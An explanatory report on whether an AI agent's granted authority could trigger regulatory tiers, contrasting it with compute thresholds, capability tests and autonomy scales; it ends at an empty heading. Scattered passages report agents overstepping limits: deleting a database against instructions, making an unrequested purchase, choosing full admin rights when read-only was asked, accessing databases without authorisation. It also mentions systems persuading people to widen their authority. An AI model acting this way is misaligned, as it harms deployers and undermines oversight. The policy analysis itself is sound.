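# Measuring an AI agent's granted authority as a basis for regulatory tiers

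## What an agent's granted authority is

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on text that can write, reason and follow instructions. A tool is any software the model can call to affect something outside itself, such as a web browser, a mailbox, an accounting program or a bank's payment service. An agent with access to the payment service can pay a supplier, while a chatbot can only explain how to do it.

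Granted authority is roughly what the person or firm running an agent has allowed it to do. Governments have begun to give advice on it. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes a framework that recommends limiting agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data. Whether anyone can measure granted authority well enough for a law to attach duties to it depends on what exactly the term covers.

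Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" still has no widely accepted definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes a model that directs its own processes and use of tools. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define an agent more plainly as a language model combined with ordinary software that calls external tools. This report uses the word in a similar sense because an agent exercises authority through its tools.

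An agent's developer makes the model, and its deployer is the person or firm that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. A deployer can be a bank or someone who connects an agent to their own mailbox. A permission is a single right, such as reading that mailbox or sending a payment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that a permission specify the resource, the operation, any bounds on value, an expiry date, whether the agent may pass it on, and what approval it requires.

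### Two agents on one model

This report's running example is an invented company that runs two agents on the same model. The memo agent drafts internal memos. The invoice agent reads the company's invoices and ledger and pays suppliers, up to €2,000 per invoice and €20,000 per day. It works overnight, and nobody approves its payments.

The €2,000 cap resembles a delegated authority limit, which is the most that an organisation's policy lets one person or system approve alone. The €20,000 cap is a cumulative limit on the total of many actions over a period, so ten payments of €2,000 use it up.

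The two agents use the same model, so no property of the model distinguishes them. A test of its bookkeeping skill, for example, would give the same result for both. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for keeping agents within bounds, makes the general point that tasks using the same model can differ in what the user has delegated.

### The definition

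An agent's granted authority is the set of actions its deployer has allowed it to take, with the limits attached to them. The limits may concern amounts, accounts, recipients, hours or expiry dates, or require someone's approval. An action is within the agent's authority only if a permission covers it and it breaks none of the limits.

*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, calls nearly the same idea the "Agent Operating Envelope". The envelope lists permitted actions, prohibited actions and required approvals within stated accounts, data, tools and counterparties. It also sets operating limits and a duration for the mandate. The framework notes that an organisation may authorise less than it could technically support, as the company does with the memo agent.

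Under this definition, whether an action is allowed can depend on what the agent has already done that day. The invoice agent's eleventh payment of €2,000 is outside its authority even though it is identical to the first, so nobody can establish the extent of that authority by inspecting actions one at a time.

Counting permissions does not work either, since one permission can grant as much authority as hundreds of others. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write standing rules for the commands it may run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 43% of active command-line users in June 2026 had a rule covering a whole programming language, such as one allowing any Python command. Such a rule is one line on the settings page, but Anthropic regards it as equivalent in practice to allowing any command.

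A deployer cannot grant an agent more authority than the deployer itself holds. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), an agent acting for an account holder may use only the privileges that person already has and has authorised it to use.

An agent's granted authority may not be written down anywhere. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode controls. A user who turns on that mode grants authority without being able to specify its extent.

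### Four things it is easy to confuse with

Capability is what the model can do if nothing stops it. Both agents in the example can compose a payment order, but only the invoice agent has permission to send one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, place a third term, affordance, between capability and permission. An affordance is an opportunity to act that the system's surroundings provide. In their example, a system may have access to a social media site, and so be able to read posts, without having permission to publish any. It may also have permission to publish but no access to the site, in which case it cannot use that permission.

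Effective authority is what the agent can do with its tools and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let software into an account). This may be more than anyone intended. Stix and colleagues cite two incidents in which an AI system took an action that a person had not permitted. One system deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. A plain-language instruction helps define what the deployer allows, but it does not block anything. Shajari (2026) formally separates capability from authority in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* and uses "effective authority" more narrowly, to mean the part of a declared ceiling that current evidence justifies.

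An agent's autonomy level is a grade of how much a person takes part in its decisions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, and *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades the two on separate scales. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that runs in the background all day without supervision and whose only tool is a calculator. This agent has high autonomy but almost no granted authority, because it may only do arithmetic.

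Agency has at least two meanings in the literature. For Feng and colleagues, it is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows or shrinks with the tools available. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, define it as a property of a system's behaviour with three parts: how rigidly the system keeps to its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal past obstacles. They propose measuring these from the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, but have not yet validated the method. A model that pursues its goals persistently but has no tools has a lot of agency in their sense and no authority, while one that gives up at the first obstacle can still be authorised to spend €20,000 a day.

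### What there is to measure

Granted authority has at least four dimensions that could be measured. Financial limits cap what an agent may spend or commit, per action and in total. Account access covers which accounts, records and systems it may enter, and what it may do in each (read, change, delete or send). Irreversibility is how hard it is to undo an action's effects, if they can be undone at all. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) ranks sending an email as more irreversible than drafting one. Autonomy duration is the time, or the number of actions, between human checks.

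The memo agent is low on all four measures. It spends nothing, has access to little, and produces drafts that a colleague can read and discard. The invoice agent has a stated financial limit, reads the company's accounts, sends payments that the company may struggle to recover, and runs all night before anyone checks its work.

### Three hard cases

An agent with read access to a hospital's medical records and no other permission cannot spend, alter or delete anything. It would score zero on a scale based only on money. But reading is an action the deployer has allowed, so the agent has granted authority, possibly a great deal of it. The important question is where the information goes next. Zhou and Zhang treat each transfer of information as a separate decision. In their account, access to a document need not include authority to transmit it, and passing a record to an outside processing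 service is a disclosure that needs its own permission. Shajari also holds that a purely informational action can require authorisation if it discloses something.

"Read-only" is therefore an incomplete description of this agent's authority. The exposure is modest if its summaries reach only the doctor who already has the file, but substantial if the agent can also put text into a web form, because a disclosed diagnosis can't be made secret again. Even the first case carries some risk. *AI-GRACE* points out that recommendations can have consequential effects without the agent executing anything, and here a doctor may act on a bad summary.

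The next case is an agent that must ask before each action and has a user who always agrees. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the original grant. Formally, this agent can do nothing without approval, but in practice it may be able to do almost anything. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users would approve a dangerous one. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

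These numbers warrant caution because Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automated check by default, and because the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake. People may well guard their own systems better. The same users also did not approve everything by reflex. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented to them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Still, the result fits the older finding, which Michael and Roesner cite, that people overwhelmed by prompts often grant too much.

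Under the definition, the approval requirement still limits the grant, because the user could refuse tomorrow. A habit of agreeing increases the agent's effective authority but doesn't change its granted authority. Clicking "don't ask again" does change the grant, since it turns a conditional permission into a standing one. (62% of Claude Code users had clicked that for shell commands, or had used the mode that skips the prompts altogether.) The habit also makes autonomy duration hard to determine. If a reflexive click counts as a human check, this agent never takes more than one action without supervision; if it doesn't, the agent may have been unsupervised for weeks.

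The remaining case is an agent holding a password that nobody meant it to use. If the memo agent finds a password for the company's payment service in a shared folder, its granted authority is still only to draft memos. But its effective authority may now exceed the invoice agent's, because the password might not come with a €2,000 cap.

Excess access of this sort is a recognised hazard. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced guidance written with allied agencies, it listed privilege escalation, in which a system acquires wider rights than its owner gave it, among the risks of AI agents. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude selected a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check caught the mismatch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends issuing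 rights for one task at a time instead of relying on "ambient" credentials, which are available to anything running in the same environment.

A password that a deployer leaves exposed adds to an agent's effective authority but not to its granted authority. The deployer is responsible for the password, and the damage would be the same if the access had been granted. But counting that access as granted would hide the difference between the two kinds of authority, which for the memo agent is the whole payment service. Both therefore have to be measured. The deployer's policy and settings are evidence of what was granted, and the rest can be found only by inspecting the credentials and tools within the agent's reach.

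### Tiers and triggers

A regulatory tier is a class within a set of rules that carries its own duties. For example, agents in a low tier might need only to be registered, while agents in a high tier might also need an outside audit. The tier trigger is the measured property that decides which set of duties applies.

In the European Union, an ordinary car licence generally covers vehicles with a maximum authorised mass of up to 3,500 kilograms, and heavier ones require a lorry licence. The threshold applies to the mass the vehicle is allowed to reach when loaded, so driving an empty lorry still requires a lorry licence. A regulatory tier based on granted authority would work the same way. The invoice agent's authority would still be €20,000 on a quiet night when it might pay out only €300.

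Organisations also sort agents into tiers for their own purposes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) covers agents that an organisation builds in-house and calls for more rigorous controls as the autonomy level rises. The duties in a regulatory tier, by contrast, come from a public authority, and the deployer cannot waive them.

Regulators could base tiers for AI on several properties. One is the number of operations used to train a model, with a compute threshold as the trigger. Boddy and Joseph would set limits by agency, with stricter limits in sensitive fields and a ceiling above which nobody may build or deploy AI. Another candidate is granted authority. The developer knows how much computing went into a model, and that number is the same wherever the model runs. The deployer sets each agent's authority separately and can change it in an afternoon. A trigger based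 on granted authority can separate the memo agent from the invoice agent, which a compute threshold would put in the same tier.

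## The argument for tiers based on authority instead of compute or capability

Legislators already divide AI into tiers, mostly by the amount of compute used to train a model or by what the model is used for. European law does not list paying suppliers as a high-risk use, so a trigger based on use would fail to separate the invoice agent from the memo agent, just as a compute threshold would. How useful an authority trigger could be depends on what the existing triggers do well and on how much of the harm from AI occurs through agents' use of their permissions.

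### The triggers legislators use now

The European Union's AI Act regulates models and uses separately. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing on the law's timetable, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. General-purpose models include the large language models behind most agents.

Capability is hard to measure directly, so Article 51 of the Act uses training compute as a proxy. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may argue that its model doesn't belong in this tier. The European Commission may also add a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include the model's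 level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models date from 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

The Act's rules for uses do not depend on computation. An annex lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Systems for a listed use are generally subject to duties on risk management, data and human oversight, regardless of the size of the model inside them. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but did not change their content, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

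California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times Europe's. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good results) or other material modification. The law's heaviest duties also depend on company size, applying to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, as the National Law Review explains.

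A developer that exceeds only the compute threshold must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. One that exceeds both thresholds must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for these documents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says that the purpose is largely to gather evidence for later laws and that New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

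### Why compute was attractive

Computation can be counted. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the operations in the main training run by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold.

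A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. SB 53 can therefore cover anyone who has begun to train a frontier model. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold.

Large training runs are also hard to hide, since they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Some proposals for international agreements depend on this. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a plan under which labs could safely publish their algorithmic advances because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster big enough to exploit them.

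A high compute threshold is also politically attractive because it exempts nearly everybody. A start-up with a modest training budget knows that it is exempt without asking a lawyer, and a regulator has only a handful of companies to watch. A trigger based on an agent's authority would have neither advantage.

### Why it has weakened as a proxy

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier of what AI can do. The figure includes the later stages of training, as California's count does, so most of the year's Claude models are not "frontier models" under SB 53. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of a larger model.

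Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own can miss strong models, and that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, outside the rules. His remarks appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', which makes the recommendation somewhat more credible than a company's advice on its own regulation usually is.

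The main cause of the slippage is better algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate at about sixfold a year, meaning that a developer needs roughly a sixth as much computation each year to reach the same capability. To compare models of different ages they pooled 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 standard tests, and fitted them all to one formula:

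score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on the test rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Old and new models are rarely run on the same tests, but the formula puts them on a common scale by using the tests that some of them share.

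If the sixfold rate has held since Newsom signed SB 53, the capability that then took 10²⁶ operations would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁵ by early December 2026, some fourteen months later. Anthropic's proposed threshold would roughly restore the law's original scope, but it would need another tenfold cut about fifteen months after that. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, so the state has a procedure for keeping up, but each cut brings smaller developers under the law. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned on 30 November 2026 that a 10²⁵ cutoff could burden smaller developers and favour better-funded ones.

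Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations. Four days later Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Sacks may have had other companies' models in mind. Still, the episode shows the limits of the claim that compute is hard to hide. Outsiders can see a data centre, but they can't see how many operations went into a particular model. Labs know the exact number but usually keep it secret for competitive reasons, so everyone else has to guess unless a law compels disclosure.

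Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The evidence that it is a poor proxy for capability is a reason to measure capability better, which is what Anthropic concludes. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the company proposes combining tests of finished models' capabilities with tests of whether they can escape monitoring and measures of how far AI is developing its own successors. An authority trigger needs separate support, because evidence against compute as a proxy for capability is not evidence for using authority.

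### Measuring capability directly

Part of that support comes from problems with capability triggers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that labs set common limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower, at 137 against 149. The evaluation set-ups differed, so the exact gaps mean little, but reinforcement learning evidently adds a lot of ability that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

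Tests of finished models have their own difficulties. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR, found that capabilities are getting harder to measure. A single score can also hide specialised skill. Ho and colleagues' formula underrated some Claude models on a coding test and overrated several on a test involving images. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill would therefore learn a limited amount from an average across all skills.

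Stix and colleagues describe a deeper problem in their Loss of Control Playbook, which concerns situations where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities would let a system cause such a situation, what those capabilities consist of, or how much of each would be too much. Companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. When the playbook appeared in 2025, Anthropic defined one by whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind defined a similar one by whether AI had substantially accelerated AI development. There is also no agreed way to treat a model that falls slightly below the thresholds for several dangerous capabilities at once.

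These objections to relying on capability alone may weaken as testing improves. A more lasting objection is that even a perfect capability test would give the memo agent and the invoice agent the same score.

### The argument from authority

The positive case has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The direct harm an agent does passes through its actions.
2. Its granted authority bounds those actions.
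3. People set that authority and can record it.
4. Therefore, the duties attached to an agent should rise with its authority.

The argument also assumes that greater potential harm should bring heavier duties. Compute thresholds are based on the same assumption.

The playbook offers the fullest published support for this approach. Stix and colleagues call a framework built on capabilities "intuitive and ideal" but think policymakers can't use one yet. They recommend acting on three things outside the model: its deployment context, affordances and permissions.

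Deployment context combines the environment with the task. An AI system that transliterates archival documents for an army and one that helps select targets operate in the same environment, but Stix and colleagues consider only the second to be in a high-stakes context. They define such contexts as settings where a malfunction would have severe effects and where complexity or lack of time could let it cascade. Their initial list is critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They would reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

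Stix and colleagues would have the deployer ask whether the task needs each affordance, and then consider every action it would make possible. The ability to create cloud accounts and manage credentials, for example, could let a system allocate itself more resources or widen its own rights. Permissions then limit the remaining affordances to the minimum the task requires. Since deployments change, they want all of this reassessed at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

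Applying this scheme to the invoice agent would change little, except perhaps to add a list of approved suppliers. The scheme helps someone decide what authority to grant, but it gives regulators no number or ranking for comparing agents' grants or assigning agents to tiers, and Stix and colleagues propose no tiers. They also focus on much larger harms. They classify the deleted database and the unwanted purchase described earlier as "deviations", too small and too easy to contain to count as loss of control. The worst harm the invoice agent could do in a night would surely be a deviation too. The playbook therefore supports the general idea that limits outside the model reduce harm, but leaves open whether anyone can grade those limits finely enough for everyday commercial agents.

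Authority can't replace its first factor, deployment context, which is close to what the European list of uses is meant to capture. An agent that may adjust one setting on a hospital's ventilators, with few permissions and no budget, is far more dangerous than one that may spend €20,000 a day on stationery. But the European list includes little about authority within a use. An agent that ranks job applicants for a recruiter and one that rejects them without asking anybody are both employment systems.

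### Harm through words and through misuse

One objection to the first premise is that a model with no tools or permissions can still tell a person something that helps them do great harm. Because the model has no granted authority, an authority trigger would put it in the lowest tier.

The premise covers only "direct" harm, which formally excludes this case because a person carries out the harmful act. That limit is reasonable for much office work. If the memo agent gets a figure wrong, a colleague has a chance to notice before acting on it, and the colleague's employer is already responsible for what the colleague does. But limiting the premise to direct harm doesn't help with the risks that SB 53 addresses. When a few pages of text could contribute to more than 50 deaths, it is little reassurance that a person would have to act on them.

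Rules on authority work on deployers who mean to comply, such as a company that wants its suppliers paid correctly. A criminal who deploys an agent will grant it everything it can use and will not register it in the appropriate tier, so the remaining safeguards against misuse are in the model itself. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether somebody can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how well the developer tests them. The legislation he outlines is therefore aimed at developers, and includes risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working within the labs.

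The first premise therefore holds for accidents and errors by agents whose deployers act in good faith. It is false as a claim about AI risk in general, and no refinement of the authority measure would make it true.

### The same permission with an abler model

The second premise depends heavily on how the deployer has written the grant of authority. An agent that stays within its limits can take only the actions it is both able and allowed to take, so its options are sometimes limited by its abilities and sometimes by its permissions.

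If the invoice agent's model is replaced with one ten times as capable, the agent still can't pay out more than its daily cap of €20,000. The cap limits the outcome, so it works the same way for any model. A rule that allows any Python command specifies the means instead, and its effect depends on the model. A weak model might use it to tidy spreadsheets, with occasional errors. A strong model could write and run almost any program under the same rule, so the deployer has in effect granted whatever the model is capable of, and that grows with each upgrade even if the settings don't change. Permission to send email is somewhere in between, because a deployer can cap the number of messages but not how persuasive they are.

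Stix and colleagues write that a system's affordances partly determine how close it can get to the ceiling of its capabilities. When a permission is open-ended, only that ceiling is left to measure. A regulator using an authority trigger would then need to add a capability test or place every open-ended permission in a high tier. The second option is crude, but it would give deployers a reason to grant narrower permissions.

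Authority also measures how large a loss could be, but not how likely it is. A more capable model may be safer with authority over the same €20,000 because it misreads fewer invoices. A duty that rose only with authority would treat reliable and unreliable agents with the same authority alike, which is defensible for insurance cover or record-keeping but less so for how often agents are audited.

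The measure of agency that Boddy and Joseph propose would come closer to likelihood. They complain that current benchmarks mix agency up with intelligence, and they hope to measure and adjust each part of a model's agency. If that worked, two agents with identical permissions could fall into different tiers because one was more likely to keep going when it should stop. But this would be another model-level trigger, and the measurement requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a commercial model over the internet does not have.

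Agents also do not always stay within their permissions, and *Trust but Verify* counts unauthorized access to external databases among the documented risks of frontier models. When an agent exceeds its permissions, they no longer limit the harm it can do. The best available reply is to judge an agent by its effective authority and to ask for evidence that its limits hold. That evidence concerns both the deployer's software, which can block an eleventh payment of €2,000 no matter what the model attempts, and the model's behavior when a limit gets in its way, which the developer is in the best position to test. Stix and colleagues concede that future systems might persuade people to grant them more authority, or get around the restrictions in ways nobody can yet foresee.

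The second premise is therefore strongest for narrow grants that ordinary software enforces from outside the model. Many useful agents don't have such grants, and commercial pressure favors broader ones. Stix and colleagues expect the incentives to grant broad permissions to grow as systems become more capable, because every restriction also makes the system less useful.

### The developer knows most, but the deployer grants

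The person who sets an agent's authority is often the one who knows least about the model. The developer knows how it trained the model, where the model failed in testing and which safeguards it added. The invented company's finance manager knows that the invoices need paying but lacks this knowledge of the model, and would bear any duties a regulator attached to the grant of authority.

The usual answer is to divide responsibility between the developer and the company deploying the agent. The company's finance manager knows things the developer can't, such as which accounts the agent can reach, whether the bank will reverse a payment and how much money the company could lose in a night. It is reasonable to hold the company responsible for those matters, and the developer for testing the model and telling customers how it behaves. European law already divides duties between a system's provider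 and its deployer. Mills reports that a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own brand on somebody else's system, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use. Legislators could write a similar rule for authority, placing heavier duties on a deployer that raises an agent's limits past some point.

A division like this works less well when the developer has made the choice in advance. Some products offer no permission settings, as Michael and Roesner found with the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, and others have defaults that few users will change. In those cases the developer has largely decided what authority the agent gets, and it would be odd for all the duties to fall on a customer who only turned it on.

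The number of businesses covered is a bigger difficulty than knowledge. SB 53's heaviest duties apply to a few very large companies, while an authority trigger would in principle apply to every business that connects an agent to a bank account. The lowest tier would have to carry almost no duties, or the paperwork would make the scheme unworkable. The third premise, that authority can be recorded, is correct, but someone must also keep the record current and be able to check it. Compute records are easier to maintain because the number of operations used in a finished training run doesn't change.

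### Which risks each trigger can reach

An authority trigger suits the harms that a well-meaning deployer's agent could do by accident, such as payments to the wrong account, deleted records, disclosures, and contracts or orders the company didn't want. These harms vary greatly between deployments of the same model, and the deployer is the one who can reduce them. A compute threshold does little to reduce them, wherever legislators set it.

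AI laboratories are a more surprising candidate for tiers based on authority. Some agents within a lab may be able to change code, use large computing clusters or start training runs. Stix and colleagues include AI research among their high-stakes contexts, and Amodei wants speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. When a lab uses its own agents, the developer and the deployer are the same company, so the objection that knowledge is divided between them does not apply. The company could also record what its agents may do before it releases anything, and a rule based on that record would still apply if better algorithms made the next model cheap to train.

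Regulators still need a model-level trigger for help with weapons, for cyberattacks by people who don't intend to comply with any rules, and for the possibility that thousands of small agents on one model fail in the same way on the same day, which no single grant of authority would reveal. For these risks, legislators will probably keep using compute as a first filter, followed by capability tests, because compute is the only one of the proposed measures that a developer can calculate before the model exists. The filter needs regular adjustment, which California's legislature partly anticipated. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

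Tiers for agents with open-ended permissions need triggers based on both authority and capability. If a company lets an agent run any command on a machine that holds its customers' records, the permission exposes the records and the model's ability determines what the agent could do to them. A regulator would need to know both to assign the agent to a tier.

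## What autonomy levels measure and what they leave out

Autonomy levels are the most developed scales available to a regulator who wants to grade agents by something other than the models inside them. Researchers, standards bodies and companies have published many of these scales, usually with about five steps from a tool that helps a person work to an agent that works alone. The steps are easy to explain, and the law on self-driving cars offers a precedent for attaching duties to them. But most of the scales grade only how much a person takes part in an agent's decisions. The ones that separate the invoice agent from the memo agent do so because they also measure what the agent is allowed to do.

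### Undersea vehicles and cars

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* treats it as the origin of such scales. Each level describes how a person and a computer share the work of choosing and carrying out an action. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. The levels don't depend on what the job is or how badly it could go.

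The best-known later scale, J3016 from the engineering society SAE, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), defines the levels by who drives and who provides the fallback when the system can't continue. At Level 1 the system supports steering or speed, and at Level 2 it supports both, while the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3 the system drives under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 the system still drives under defined conditions, but it doesn't need a person to reduce the risk when it can't continue. At Level 5 it can drive wherever a human could.

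J3016 assigns roles based on how the driving system is designed, regardless of what people do. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. By the same reasoning, a user who clicks "approve" on every request without reading it would still count as supervising the agent.

### The user's role

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role left to its user, the person or other agent that issued the request. They illustrate all five levels with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release. The agent has the same model, tools (a browser, code execution and document writing) and computer at every level.

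| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes code while the user does the research | Direct everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share, such as reading reports, while the user analyses data | Edit the plan or take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Does the research, asking which literature to explore and whether its references are reliable | Comment, pause the work or request changes |
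| 4 | Approver | Chooses its own sources and data, and stops only for a login, a missing key or a sign-off | Approve, reject or supply credentials |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the finished report without asking anything | Read the log or press an emergency off-switch |

Among real products, Feng and colleagues place Microsoft Copilot at level 1. They place OpenAI's Operator at level 2, despite its name.

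The argument for treating autonomy as a design choice is that it can vary while the model and tools stay the same. A very capable agent can be built to consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. Other researchers tie autonomy to capability. In the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, as Lassiter and Bent describe them, higher autonomy becomes possible as AI advances towards general intelligence. The difference matters for regulation because, if autonomy is a design choice, a law can require someone to give an agent less of it.

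The test that Feng and colleagues propose for finding an agent's level partly undermines this separation. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and it is at level 5 if it reaches a pass mark. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals and rejections, then advice, and so on until the agent passes, and the help it needed determines its level.

Suppose the company gives the invoice agent a better model and leaves every setting alone. The new agent gets stuck less often, so it passes with less help. It could move from level 4 to level 5 even though nobody made a design decision about its autonomy. Lowering the pass mark could have the same effect.

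### Certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest using the levels in "autonomy certificates". A certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer would be a third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit METR or a private company. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

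To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent for private testing, along with an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. Feng and colleagues model it on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The issuer would run its own evaluations, then grant the certificate or ask for a revised submission.

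The certificate could become void if the agent's technical specification or environment changed, for example if the agent gained a tool that can manipulate a database or moved from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then have to apply again, although minor updates could go through faster.

The listed conditions do not include spending limits. If the company raised the invoice agent's cap from €2,000 to €200,000 in its payment software, the model, prompts, tools and environment would stay the same, and the user would be no more involved than before. The certificate would presumably remain valid, whereas adding a calculator could require another review.

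### Liability

*Levels of Autonomy*, a 2024 workshop paper by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, used a scale for another purpose, to help decide who should be liable when an agent causes harm. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, develops the idea. Its five levels reflect how general the agent's functions are, who controls when and how it acts, and what outside tools and environments it can reach.

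The model is British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, if a car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, responsibility falls on an "Authorised Self-Driving Entity", which Interface says is typically the manufacturer or software developer. A person in the driver's seat keeps other duties, such as making sure the insurance is valid and passengers wear seatbelts. Under a 2018 act that covers civil claims, the insurer pays the victim promptly and then seeks the money from whoever was at fault.

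Interface applies the same principle to agents. Users would generally be liable for agents at levels 1 to 3, and liability would shift towards developers at levels 4 and 5, although the brief's summary has the shift begin at level 3. Strict liability, which holds a party responsible even if it took reasonable care, might be appropriate at level 5.

Autonomy is a sensible measure for this purpose because negligence depends on who could have prevented the harm, and a person who had to approve an action could have stopped it. But while a car's manufacturer decides how much the car does by itself, the company in the running example decided that nobody would approve the invoice agent's payments. Moving liability to the developer would reward the company for removing that check. Interface recognises this problem and wants users to keep a duty of care when they choose and oversee an agent.

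The comparison with cars has other limits. British law requires official authorisation before a self-driving car goes on the road, and Interface notes that agents have no equivalent. When the brief appeared in April 2025, self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads, so there was little evidence that the law worked. Even a scale that allocates liability well doesn't measure how large a loss could be.

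### Reading the code

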